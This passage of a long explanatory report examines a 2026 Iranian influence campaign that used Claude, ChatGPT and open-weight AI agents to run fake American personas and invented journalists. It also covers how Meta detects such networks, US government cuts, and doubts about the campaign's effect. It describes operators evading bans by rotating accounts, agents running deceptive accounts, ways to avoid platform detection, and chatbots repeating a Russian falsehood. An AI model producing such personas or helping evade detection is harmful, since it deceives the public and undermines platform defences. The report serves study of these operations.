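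Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical clues with other companies and researchers. The institutions lost access to Claude but kept the manuals, persona designs and posting schedules it had already written, along with their staff and channels. The Mashhad group paid to promote its material across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, where neither Anthropic nor Meta can remove anything. A manual for running personas would be just as useful to a team using an open-weight model.

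Nobody has publicly tied the meme network to an institution in this way. If its operators had planned the campaign in conversations with Claude or ChatGPT, they might have carelessly revealed their employer too. Such disclosures may be the most important thing investigators lose when operators move to their own hardware, because an operator who easily gets around a ban with a new phone number still can't take back a statement about where they work.

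#### Fake journalists, 2025–2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI disclosed an operation it called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators had invented seven Western journalists, including "Ervin B. Hoskins", "Noah Lamington" and "Sophia Gonzalez", according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles under the seven names at roughly a dozen outlets. The articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

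OpenAI could see most of the process, while an editor who received a pitch saw only a polite email from a freelancer. The network's operators asked ChatGPT in Persian to polish English articles about the war, fit them to each publication's submission rules and draft messages to editors, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news* (2026). They also asked for biographies of the supposed writers and dozens of batches of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster that criticizes the Iranian government.

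The articles were often nuanced, which would have made them hard to spot. One by "Hoskins", about France's decision to bar the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir, criticized him but also expressed support for Israel's security.

OpenAI banned the accounts, but the articles had been appearing for more than a year by the time it announced the bans. OpenAI may have found the operation much earlier and kept watching to learn more, or it may have missed the operation for months. Either way, a company that can see misuse won't necessarily stop it quickly.

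The ban also didn't affect the articles already published, which only the outlets could withdraw. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, had published at least 21 of them under four of the names. It said it had removed articles identified as AI-generated and was reviewing how it accepts opinion pieces. The X and Instagram accounts of "Hoskins" appeared to be suspended. But the operators had learned which editors would accept their work, and they could invent new writers and polish the next article with another model.

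### Why didn't the operators all switch?

The fake journalists submitted articles throughout the first half of 2026, when the meme network was active. The propagandists Anthropic caught were using Claude after the war began. So Iranian operators kept using closed models, at some risk of exposure, while others reportedly ran agents on open ones.

This suggests that open-weight models were not a full substitute for closed ones, at least for some work. A long article has to convince an English-language editor, while a meme needs only a line or two, so a writer of articles has more reason to want the best available model. Users of a closed model also don't have to buy processors or maintain software. But the operators may not have considered any of this. They worked for different institutions, and some may simply have used the tool they knew.

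OpenAI and Anthropic can count only the operations that used their own models, so their reports would miss any Iranian groups that had switched to open models on private hardware. The steady run of cases shows that closed models remained useful to Iranian operators, but it doesn't show what share of those operators used open models.

Outsiders sometimes learn about a privately run model because its users also rely on a closed one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it and revealed that the wider operation used locally run models. The refusal apparently did not stop the operation, but the user's continued use of ChatGPT exposed a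 program that OpenAI would otherwise have had no way to see.

An operator can also use a closed model to build a system and a local one to run it. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, and Anthropic acknowledged that banning the consultant had no effect on it. Similarly, Claude or ChatGPT might help write the software for a network of fake accounts over a few weeks, and an open-weight model might then run the accounts for a year. The closed model's maker could notice only during those weeks, and much of what it saw would look like ordinary programming.

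People can also get around the access controls on closed models. The person behind the fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In one hacking case, criminals used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks. Chan's contrast is still correct, since a company can close an account or cancel a key when it discovers the misuse, but a determined operator can keep replacing them.

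### Other ways to stop a campaign

An Instagram campaign needs Instagram accounts, and Meta can remove them without knowing which model the operators use. Meta removed the Iranian network, and the OECD's collection of AI incidents lists the removal as *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026). Nothing in Meta's description of the removal suggests that the company knew which model the operators had used.

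Some evidence suggests that accounts matter more than models. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that some posts from an AI-generated batch could receive tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them was probably one of the main reasons. If so, when a platform removes an established meme page, the operator can't replace it by downloading another model.

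Agents weaken this defense if they can open new accounts faster than a platform removes them, though they would still have to rebuild each account's audience. Open-weight models would be most dangerous if agents also became good at rebuilding audiences, because the platforms would be the only companies able to interrupt a campaign, and they would see it only after it had begun.

### The case for open weights

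Much of what researchers know about agent-run campaigns comes from experiments with open-weight models, including the simulations by Orlando and colleagues and by Olejnik and colleagues. Both teams needed a model to write propaganda for days at a time, which a closed model's maker might have blocked or mistaken for a real operation. Other researchers can also download the same weights and repeat the experiments. If a closed model's maker changes or retires it, nobody outside the company can check the results.

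Platforms and newsrooms can use open-weight models for defense. A platform that wants to search private messages for signs of a fake persona may not want to send them to another company, and it can avoid doing so by running a model on its own servers. Companies that can build their own models benefit less. OpenAI used its own models to investigate the 2024 operation, and a large company such as Meta can train whatever it needs. Universities and small organizations gain the most because they have fewer alternatives.

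### Possible responses

In the reprint, Chan describes the problem but doesn't propose a rule for open-weight models, and neither do the officials. Restricting the release of weights, the most obvious response, would have done little about this campaign. Operators who already have a model can keep using their copy indefinitely. The models were also Chinese, so an American restriction wouldn't have bound the companies that released them. A restriction might still make sense for a future model that was much better at running agents, if the governments of the main AI-producing countries agreed on it, but it would hinder researchers and businesses as well as propagandists.

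Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. That approach suits specialized subjects that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. But influence operations rely on ordinary skills, such as writing a joke, remembering a biography and filling in a form. A model without those skills would be useless for most other purposes.

Governments could also require hosting companies to verify their customers' identities and investigate suspicious use. This would restore some of the oversight that closed models allow, but only over operators who rent hardware. Iran's government could presumably afford its own hardware for a campaign of this size, so the rule would be more useful against small companies and individuals.

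OpenAI and Anthropic have put more emphasis on sharing evidence. Anthropic wrote that it hoped its case studies would help other developers recognize similar patterns, and it found a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI committed to working with industry, civil society and government. Both companies sell closed models, so they benefit commercially when people see monitoring as an advantage. Their case studies are still valuable, but they cover only what the monitoring caught and can't show how much it missed.

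If a campaign runs its model on private hardware, platforms would have to supply most of the evidence to AI companies. Meta could pass on the phrases, images and internet addresses from a network it has removed, and OpenAI and Anthropic could search their records for anyone who had used them. The search could find an operator who ran the accounts on an open-weight model but asked Claude to fix the code, or ChatGPT to translate a report for a superior.

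## How was the network found and removed?

Meta found the Iranian accounts through an internal investigation, removed them from Facebook and Instagram, and published the case on August 27, 2026. No public source documents a removal by anyone else, although at least one newspaper credited US intelligence with dismantling the network.

### The order of events

Only the last events have firm dates. Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026, and the Times placed the accounts' activity in the same months, so Meta probably removed them by about the end of June. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that Meta also told US law enforcement about the operation, but apparently didn't say when or name the agency. If the June estimate is right, the public learned of the network about two months after Meta removed it.

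As far as the record shows, Meta found these accounts on its own, though it didn't explain what prompted its investigation. It said how it found a network in only four of its nine case studies. It credited its own investigations in three of them, including this one, and a tip from OpenAI about the fake Burke Institute in the fourth. It didn't credit a government agency in any of the four, but an agency could have asked Meta not to disclose its help.

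#### What US intelligence did

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, US intelligence, large technology companies and security experts worked to find out who was behind the campaigns and what methods they used. The Jerusalem Post wrote that these groups had traced the campaigns to their sources. Neither article described anyone in government removing an account.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarized the Times article the day it was published, under an Arabic headline about US intelligence dismantling an Iranian network of AI agents. The summary doesn't mention a takedown, so the headline is wrong, or at least unsupported by the text below it.

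The US government sometimes attacks influence operations directly. CNN (2026) reported that weeks before the 2024 election, hackers from the military's Cyber Command targeted the servers and key staff of at least two Russian companies that were spreading propaganda. The companies kept producing content through Election Day, though one source said the operation had slowed them down. The public didn't hear about it for more than a year, so a secret operation against the Iranian network is possible, but nobody has reported one.

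#### Other platforms and agencies

None of the coverage of this network mentions a removal by X or TikTok, although the Times listed both among the platforms the campaigns used. Either company could have removed accounts without announcing it. TikTok reported in 2026 that people were using AI to create accounts and content on its platform, but the Times didn't connect that report to Iran.

X has removed other pro-Iranian accounts. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, followed two networks of about 20 X accounts each during the first month of the war. The networks' size kept changing as X removed accounts and new ones appeared. ISD found no sign that a state ran either network, except that Iranian embassies and other officials shared posts from one of them.

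The coverage also doesn't mention an FBI advisory, an indictment or a Justice Department seizure of websites. The department seized domains from Russian operators in 2024, but Meta listed no websites for the Iranian network, so there may have been nothing to seize. Prosecutors would need names to indict anyone, and nobody has published any.

### How a platform finds a network

Meta did not describe step by step how it investigated these accounts, but its report and descriptions of other cases show how such investigations usually work.

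#### The first suspicious account

An investigation can start with a user complaint, a tip from another company or an automated alert. The accounts tagged journalists and politicians, who could have reported them, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

Suppose the first account belongs to the invented student in Atlanta. When its operator opens Instagram, Meta receives an internet address that roughly shows where the connection comes from and which company provides it. A proxy relays the operator's traffic, so Meta sees the proxy's address instead of the one in Iran. An operator can also relay traffic through a rented server, which has a hosting address, meaning one that belongs to a company that rents out servers.

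The Iranian operators used only American and Canadian addresses of these two kinds, which would defeat a simple check for Iranian connections. But most students use Instagram on a phone, over a home or mobile network, so an account that connects only through rented servers looks a little odd. That gives an investigator a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove the account is fake, since many real people use VPNs to protect their privacy.

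#### Links to other accounts

The investigator then looks for accounts that have something in common with the student's. They might use the same server or device, have been opened on the same day, or always like one another's posts within minutes.

Such links can be easy to see. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* connects a group of TikTok accounts that posted videos appearing to celebrate Iranian women. Most of the accounts were created around February 2026, and all had posted videos with the same caption. Alethea sells software that detects coordination, so it has a reason to publicize such finds, but anyone could check whether the captions were identical. Meta found a subtler link in a Russian network aimed at Hungary, whose operators renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before a campaign.

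One link is seldom enough, because covert accounts are rare and coincidences are common. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to a covert network. An automated test catches 90% of them, but it also flags 1% of genuine accounts. That sounds accurate, but more than 99% of the accounts it flagged would be genuine. Requiring an account to fail several such tests changes the result:

| Tests an account must fail | Covert accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Covert share of all flagged |
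|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

These numbers are invented, and they assume that the tests' errors are unrelated, which is often untrue of real tests. For example, a marketing agency that runs accounts for ten restaurants will use the same office connection and post at the same times, so it could fail two tests for a single innocent reason. Requiring three failures is more cautious, but it would miss 27 of the 100 covert accounts in the table.

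#### The rest of the network

Investigators can find many of the missing accounts by starting again from each one they have confirmed. If the student's account shares a device with that of a graphic designer in San Diego, they check what the designer's account has in common with others, and continue until they find only weak links. If they go further, they may mistake a real American fan who shares every meme from the student's page for a member of the network.

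According to The Record, Meta found the early-stage Iranian network through its coordinated behavior and its links to Iranian operations Meta had already identified. Meta has investigated 41 Iranian networks, so it has many old records to compare with new accounts.

#### Removal and sharing

A platform has good reason to remove the whole network at once. If it removes accounts one by one, the operators can move the rest to new servers and devices before investigators finish.

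Meta then shares threat indicators with other companies and researchers. These are most useful when an operation has its own websites, because other platforms can look for links to the same domains. The meme network had no known websites. Its proxy addresses would be less useful, since operators can change them within minutes and unrelated people may use the same ones. Repeated images or account names would probably help other platforms more.

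#### Watching for a return

After a takedown, Meta uses automated and manual detection to look for the same people coming back, which they often do. The Russian campaign that Meta calls Doppelganger suddenly stopped in late January 2026, then returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. Meta acknowledges in its report that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them". Meta hasn't reported a return by the operators of the American meme accounts.

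### Why good writing doesn't hide the links

The student's followers see only a caption and a picture, but Meta also sees when the account was opened, every login, the device used and everything the account liked. If the student's account posted a joke about a senator from a server that the San Diego designer's account had used ten minutes earlier, Meta could link the two however well the joke was written. AI can help an account pass a check for clumsy English, but it doesn't affect checks for shared devices and timing.

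AI agents may add some links between accounts. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents that knew who their teammates were re-shared almost only each other's posts. A platform could find this pattern without reading the posts. Agents that run on the same computer may also pause at the same time when it fails.

Automation prevents some human mistakes, and software can wait a random number of minutes before each post. A careful operator could also give every account its own device, address and phone number, though this would cost more and reduce the advantage of using agents.

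Iranian operators have already tried to keep their accounts separate. The operators of the Africa network used "clean devices" that had no connection to their other accounts. In the Azerbaijan network, each media brand had its own operators and devices, and the operators kept reserve accounts in case Meta removed the main ones. Meta still caught both networks, so separating accounts is evidently difficult.

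### Does behavioral detection still work?

Meta wrote that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It said it had found the networks in its report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of connections between accounts. All of these networks used AI in some form, so using AI doesn't make an operation impossible to detect.

Meta's evidence covers only the networks it caught. If agents had run ten others well enough to escape notice, the report would look the same. Meta also didn't publish error rates with its judgment, so outsiders can't tell how many covert accounts its methods miss or how many genuine ones they flag.

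Effective removal was not always quick. The Iranian meme accounts had built a large following by the time Meta removed them, and the early-stage network had operated on Meta's platforms for at least a few months.

Outsiders' findings and complaints offer some check on Meta's judgment. Instagram's own data placed most of the Clemson network's Instagram accounts in Iran, which gave Meta a strong clue, yet outsiders could apparently still examine the accounts in 2026. Meta may have missed them, or it may have been watching them to find the rest of the network. Users have also accused Meta more broadly of failing to identify Iranian "state-sponsored influence", according to *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* (Combs, 2026). The board reviews Meta's content decisions. An accusation doesn't show that the accounts were Iranian, though, and people often suspect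 that those they disagree with are foreign agents.

IntelEye's campaign is the closest to a real test of how well platforms catch accounts run by AI agents. If the platforms disabled every purchased account that didn't work, they stopped about 90% of the 10,000 accounts. Even under that assumption, which is the most favorable to the platforms, agents controlled about 1,000 working accounts for a time. The result is also weak evidence about Iran's network, because a batch of 10,000 purchased accounts is probably easier to spot than 35 accounts with detailed personas.

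*IO Factory* can't settle the matter because its simulated platform has no defender to catch the agents. Adding one would help researchers study timing and writing style, but simulated accounts have no phones or internet addresses, which are among the clues Meta relies on most.

A platform could run a better test by hiring a team to operate agent accounts secretly, with harmless posts, and counting how many its investigators found. Outsiders could estimate the total from two independent lists of networks:

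estimated total = networks Meta found × networks outsiders found ÷ networks both found

In another invented example, Meta finds nine networks and outsiders find six, with three on both lists. The estimated total is then 18, which would mean Meta missed half. The method fails if both groups tend to find the same careless operators, because the overlap is then large and the estimate too low.

Meta's judgment is probably right about networks like those in its report, but it is much weaker evidence about agents designed to avoid detection. Meta seems to recognize this, since it called the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite". It also expects future contests to depend less on content quality than on scale and how quickly each side adapts.

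### What was left of the US government's defenses?

A platform sees what happens on its own service, while intelligence agencies can sometimes read operators' messages or trace their money. So the government can find networks that a platform has missed and warn several platforms about the same operation. But by 2026 the Trump administration had closed or reduced the main offices that did this work. The table combines details from CNN, Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) and The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.

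| Office | What it did about foreign influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people investigated operations and passed intelligence to social media companies | The attorney general dissolved it in February 2025 |
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda | The administration formally closed it in April 2025, after Congress let its funding expire |
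| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined intelligence from different agencies and helped warn the public | ODNI announced in August 2025 that it would move the core functions to other offices |
| CISA | Passed intelligence to local election offices and helped them with security | It lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff, and the administration paused its election work |

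CNN described the ODNI center as shut down, while The Record wrote that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, had scaled it back. The accounts may differ because the law doesn't let ODNI formally close the center until 2028, according to Just Security.

#### The administration's reasons

The administration accused these programs of censoring Americans and interfering in US elections. In her order on the FBI task force, Attorney General Pam Bondi also cited "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). ODNI called its center "redundant" because other parts of the intelligence community did some of the same work. Gabbard also said broader cuts at ODNI would save hundreds of millions of dollars.

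The complaint about censorship has some basis. During Trump's first term, CISA alerted social media companies to posts with false information about voting, at the urging of election officials from both parties. Some of those posts presumably came from Americans. This work is delicate because an agency that went looking for anti-Republican memes like the network's would mostly find real Americans expressing their opinions.

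But the government can look for foreign operators without judging what they post, as Meta does. Just Security argued that the ODNI center had not recommended censoring particular sources or told citizens what to believe. The argument about redundancy is harder to judge from outside because it depends on whether the offices that took over the work had enough people. The Brennan Center, which opposed the cuts, thought that dividing the center's duties had fragmented them.

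#### What the cuts changed

The FBI task force had been one way for platforms to learn about foreign accounts, but Meta found the Iranian network without it. Its absence may matter more for X and TikTok, if the network had accounts there, because nobody has reported that Meta's information reached either company through the government. It's unclear who at the FBI, if anyone, now handles reports like the one Meta made to law enforcement. The bureau told CNN in January that its Counterintelligence Division and field offices were still working against foreign influence.

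Emerson Brooking, who studies influence operations at the Atlantic Council, exaggerated in March when he told Tuquero (2026) of PolitiFact that "we have effectively made ourselves blind to this threat". US intelligence helped investigate the Iranian campaign, and in October it gave Congress a classified assessment that named Iran among the countries trying to influence Americans, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. Two senior Democrats said the assessment found no country trying to hack election infrastructure or change votes. They also reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*.

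The larger loss seems to have been in sharing intelligence. In the spring, Gabbard had assigned two officials to coordinate the agencies' work on election threats, and ODNI said it would follow the existing rules for notifying people about foreign interference. But Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, doubted this would be enough. He told The Record that the cuts at CISA had left no clear way to pass the agencies' findings to local officials.

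Reporting from the fall supports Warner's concern. In mid-October, sources described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). On November 1, two days before the midterms, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. CNN had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts (Political Wire, 2026, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*).

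Before the 2024 election, intelligence officials warned the public in regular briefings and in statements about particular fake videos. In 2026, Americans learned about the Iranian meme accounts from Meta and about the AI agents from anonymous officials.

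## Did the campaign influence Americans?

Nobody has published evidence that the Iranian accounts changed how any American thought or voted. The accounts built an audience, and some of it responded, which is more than many covert networks achieve. But people can follow a page, see its posts and like them without changing their minds.

### Followers, reach, engagement and opinion

| Measure | What it counts | What is known about the meme network |
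|---|---|---|
| Followers | Accounts that chose to receive the posts | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Reach | Accounts that saw at least one post | "Moderate," by Meta's estimate |
| Engagement | Likes, comments, shares and other responses | "Meaningful but limited," according to a Meta spokesperson |
| Changed opinion | People who think or act differently because of the posts | No published measurement |

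The descriptions of reach and engagement come from Axios, which gave no numbers for either. "Moderate" could mean a hundred thousand people or several million. Axios noted that state-backed campaigns have typically had low reach and engagement, so Meta probably meant that this one did better than usual. Meta almost certainly has more precise figures, since Instagram shows even ordinary business accounts how many accounts their posts reached.

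Reach can be much larger or smaller than the number of followers. Followers who rarely open Instagram may never see a meme page's posts, and people who don't follow the page may see one because a friend shared it.

Engagement is usually far lower than the number of views. After the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, narratives from Iranian accounts got an estimated 224 million views but only about 126,000 engagements, or roughly one for every 1,800 views, according to CSIS. A reporter could make the same campaign sound enormous or trivial by choosing which number to cite, and neither number measures whether anyone believed the posts.

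The clearest result is a failure, since no politician or news outlet accepted the operators' proposals to collaborate.

### Who were the followers?

The figure of 79,400 counts accounts, although the Times wrote of "people". One person can have several accounts, and a program can run thousands.

Some of the followers may have been bots. Meta reported fake engagement in other networks but not in this one, and it didn't say whether it had excluded fake followers from the count. People who run bots also have them follow popular pages for unrelated reasons, such as making the bots look more like real users.

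Other followers probably lived outside the United States. Meta identified Americans as the intended audience, but people in other countries also follow American politics and may enjoy jokes about it. If a third of the followers lived abroad, for example, about 53,000 would be in the United States.

The real Americans among the followers probably disliked Republicans already, so the memes probably didn't convert them. The memes might still have made them angrier or more likely to vote or donate, which would also be influence. But a follower count can't separate those effects from the views that led people to follow the page.

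### How large was the audience?

The network was fairly successful by the standards of Meta's August report. The table lists some of the networks that Meta removed and gives each one's following on Instagram or Facebook Pages, whichever was larger.

| Network | Followers | Accounts or Pages they followed | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, commercial operation | 248,000 on Instagram | 1,044 | $100 |
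| France and Spain, pro-Russian | 184,200 on Pages | 24 | $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed at Americans | 79,400 on Instagram | 31 | None listed |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 77,200 on Instagram | 96 | None listed |
| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, Libya and others | 64,600 on Pages | 24 | $27,600 |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 15,200 on Pages | 4 | $1,400 |
| Russia, fake Burke Institute | 200 on Instagram | 8 | $6,400 |

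The American meme accounts had the second-most Instagram followers of any network in the report, after the Israeli network, and the highest average, at least 2,560 per account. The operators apparently gained these followers without buying ads, and may simply have been good at choosing memes.

An audience of 79,400 people is small compared with the American electorate. It would equal about one in 1,260 voters in an election with 100 million voters, which is somewhat fewer than have voted in recent midterms.

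Suppose, generously, that every follower was an American voter and that the memes changed the votes of 1% of them. That would be 794 votes, or an average of fewer than two in each of the 435 House districts. If the posts reached ten times as many voters and were just as persuasive, they would change about 18 votes per district. Very few races are that close. The followers could have been concentrated in a few places, and the personas' claimed home cities don't show where the followers lived.

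### Why changed opinion is hard to measure

The best way to find out whether the memes worked would be an experiment. Researchers would randomly choose who saw them, then ask everyone the same questions about the Republican Party. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference in their answers too large to be chance would come from the memes. Comparing followers with other people would be misleading, because the followers probably disliked Republicans more to begin with.

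Ordinary opinion surveys wouldn't help much either. If one voter in 1,260 followed the accounts, a survey of 1,500 voters would include about one follower. Researchers would need Meta's records to find enough people who had seen the posts, and would also need to know what those people thought beforehand.

Some operators have tried to measure opinion themselves. One network run by the Russian organization ANO Dialog placed flattering coverage of the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev on American websites and promoted it. Meta found that the network also distributed surveys at the same time, asking whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively. The surveys suggest that the operators didn't think followers or likes were enough to measure success. But even a rise in approval wouldn't have proved that the campaign worked, since Dmitriev was also in the real news. Meta reported nothing similar about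 the Iranian operators.

### What other campaigns achieved

Researchers studying earlier campaigns have learned more about who saw propaganda, and what they did with it, than about whether it changed their minds. For example, a tiny share of Twitter users saw most of the content from Russia's 2016 operation there, which limits how many people it could have persuaded.

#### Changing the subject

Researchers at Clemson University have instead measured the effect on what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, about their study of Storm-1516. This Russian campaign invents stories, publishes them online and uses influencers to spread them in communities that want to believe them. Real users then repeat the stories without knowing where they came from.

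The study followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign did, and the story was hard to discuss without using the word "Cartier." The researchers could therefore measure what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained a story's keyword, and compare that share before and after the story appeared.

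On average, a story about an invented purchase accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after its release. Linvill said any marketing company would be proud of that share.

This is good evidence that a covert campaign can put a subject into a large public conversation. It doesn't show that people believed the stories, because a word count includes posts that mock or debunk them and any posts by the campaign's own influencers. Linvill didn't think belief was the goal, and argued that changing the conversation can be just as powerful because policymakers may mistake that conversation for public opinion.

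The Iranian meme accounts would be much harder to study this way, because Americans were already making huge numbers of jokes about Republicans, and such jokes contain no word that only an Iranian operator would have introduced. The accounts also probably changed the national conversation much less than the Russians of Storm-1516, who introduced new subjects instead of adding to a popular one.

#### Reaching people who already agree

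The CSIS study of 19 suspected Iranian accounts on Bluesky is closer in subject. It covered 9,012 posts from the first month of the war and sorted them by theme:

- Posts that seemed designed to deepen divisions over the war averaged 150 reposts, 470 likes and 28 replies. An estimated 293,666 users viewed them.
- Posts that blamed Israel for the war averaged 54 reposts and 142 likes.
- Posts that praised Iran's military and leaders averaged 45 reposts and 138 likes.

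If these accounts were Iranian, Iran did best when it posted about American disputes rather than about itself. That may help explain why the meme network concentrated on American politics.

The suspicious accounts achieved less than the averages suggest, though. Only about 58% of the posts were written by the 19 accounts. The rest were other people's posts that they had shared, and some may already have been popular. The accounts also stayed mainly within 15 communities that had few outside ties, and 61% of Americans already disapproved of the war. An antiwar post can get hundreds of likes from people who oppose the war without persuading any supporters of the war.

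#### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers can test AI persuasion more directly by having volunteers discuss a political question with a chatbot and comparing their opinions before and after. If some volunteers discuss an unrelated subject instead, the researchers can separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues noted that laboratory and experimental evidence had supported fears about AI propaganda in principle, but that its usefulness in real campaigns remained hard to establish.

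Even a large effect in a conversation might not carry over to Instagram memes. A volunteer in a study has agreed to talk and may pay attention for several minutes, while someone scrolling through a feed may look at a meme for a second or two. A chatbot can also ask why a person supports a candidate and respond to that reason, whereas a meme shows everyone the same joke. Finally, researchers can assign the chatbot to people who disagree with it, but people are unlikely to follow a page that makes fun of their own party.

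An experiment based on a single conversation could overestimate the memes' effect, but it could also underestimate it. A follower may see the same message many times over several months, from what appears to be a fellow American, and may see friends approve of it, which a single conversation doesn't reproduce.

Conversation experiments are more relevant to AI agents that argue with people one-on-one, which could become a serious method of persuasion because one operator could run many conversations at once. But as far as anyone has reported, the Iranian operators used private messages only to propose collaborations.

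### The debate over effects

DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote in October 2026 that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it was still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Much of the evidence about AI propaganda fits this view. The fake Burke Institute, for example, attracted only a few hundred followers despite its elaborate personas.

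The meme network is a partial exception because it attracted followers, but that doesn't show whether it persuaded them.

Propaganda might also do harm without persuading people directly. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta said that fake likes and shares make users think a position has more support than it does. This can influence or crowd out genuine discussion. This concern is compatible with DiResta's doubts about persuasion, because a false impression of public opinion can affect people without changing their own views.

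A member of Congress who sees dozens of apparent constituents angry about a vote might change position to satisfy voters who don't exist. The Iranian operators tagged politicians, so they may have hoped for this, but there is no public sign that it worked. Millions of Americans really held the views the operators were promoting, so a few dozen accounts could only slightly exaggerate how common those views were. The same number of accounts might seriously distort a debate about an obscure local issue.

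#### Cumulative effects

Many campaigns with tiny effects could together have an important one. Meta, which has disrupted hundreds of covert networks worldwide, says such networks target the United States more often than any other country. A study of one network could find no measurable effect even if all the networks together had made Americans a little more hostile toward one another.

The campaign may have influenced Americans, but this is very hard to test. Followers of the Iranian accounts also saw posts from real politicians, news outlets and friends, probably in much greater numbers. If their opinions changed over six months, it would be difficult to tell how much the memes contributed. Effects can also fade between exposures or cancel out when foreign campaigns support opposite sides. The possibility of influence is a good reason to keep studying these operations, but it isn't evidence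 that this one had a large effect.

#### Loss of trust

A campaign can also do damage once people learn about it. People who know that Iran invented a left-wing student in Atlanta may be less likely to believe a real student there. They can also dismiss an opponent as a foreign bot without answering the argument. Publicity that exaggerates a campaign's power could make this worse, so it helps to report the campaign's size accurately.

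Foreign operators aren't the only cause of distrust, and may not be the main one. In June 2026, Trump said in a televised address to the nation that American elections had been "left vulnerable to being rigged and stolen". A presidential address reaches far more Americans than 31 Instagram accounts do. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, wrote that Trump had undermined public confidence in elections.

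#### AI chatbots as a new audience

Propaganda can now also reach people through AI products. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would have ignored the video might trust the same claim from a chatbot.

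As far as anyone can tell, influence through chatbots matters less for the meme network, because a chatbot can more easily repeat a false accusation as fact than turn a joke about Republicans into an answer to a question. The Iranian articles by invented journalists would be better suited to this kind of influence.

### What happened in the midterms?

Meta removed the accounts before the midterms on November 3, probably months before. The accounts could have shaped opinions that lasted until the vote, but the operators would have needed new accounts to respond to events in the final weeks of the election campaign.

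Iran was still active in the fall. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia had been the most aggressive country in online campaigns around the midterms, and that China and Iran were also active. The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations*, summarizing an article in Britain's *Telegraph*, reports that Iranian officials had acknowledged covert efforts to disrupt the American and Israeli elections, including the recruitment of operatives and cyber teams. This claim concerns plans and capabilities, and doesn't show that the efforts succeeded.

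In mid-October, X suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). Some could have belonged to the Iranian campaign that the Times described, but the combined total doesn't show how many accounts were Iranian or whether AI agents ran any of them.

Later reports drew more attention to Russia and China. Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics from earlier elections. ABC News (2026) reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that the research company Graphika had found accounts from a Chinese campaign called Spamouflage posing as American voters on X.

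Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and did better than polls had predicted. The makers of the anti-Republican memes presumably wanted this result, but it is very poor evidence that they helped bring it about. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and most Americans disapproved of the war with Iran. The results would probably have been much the same without the accounts.

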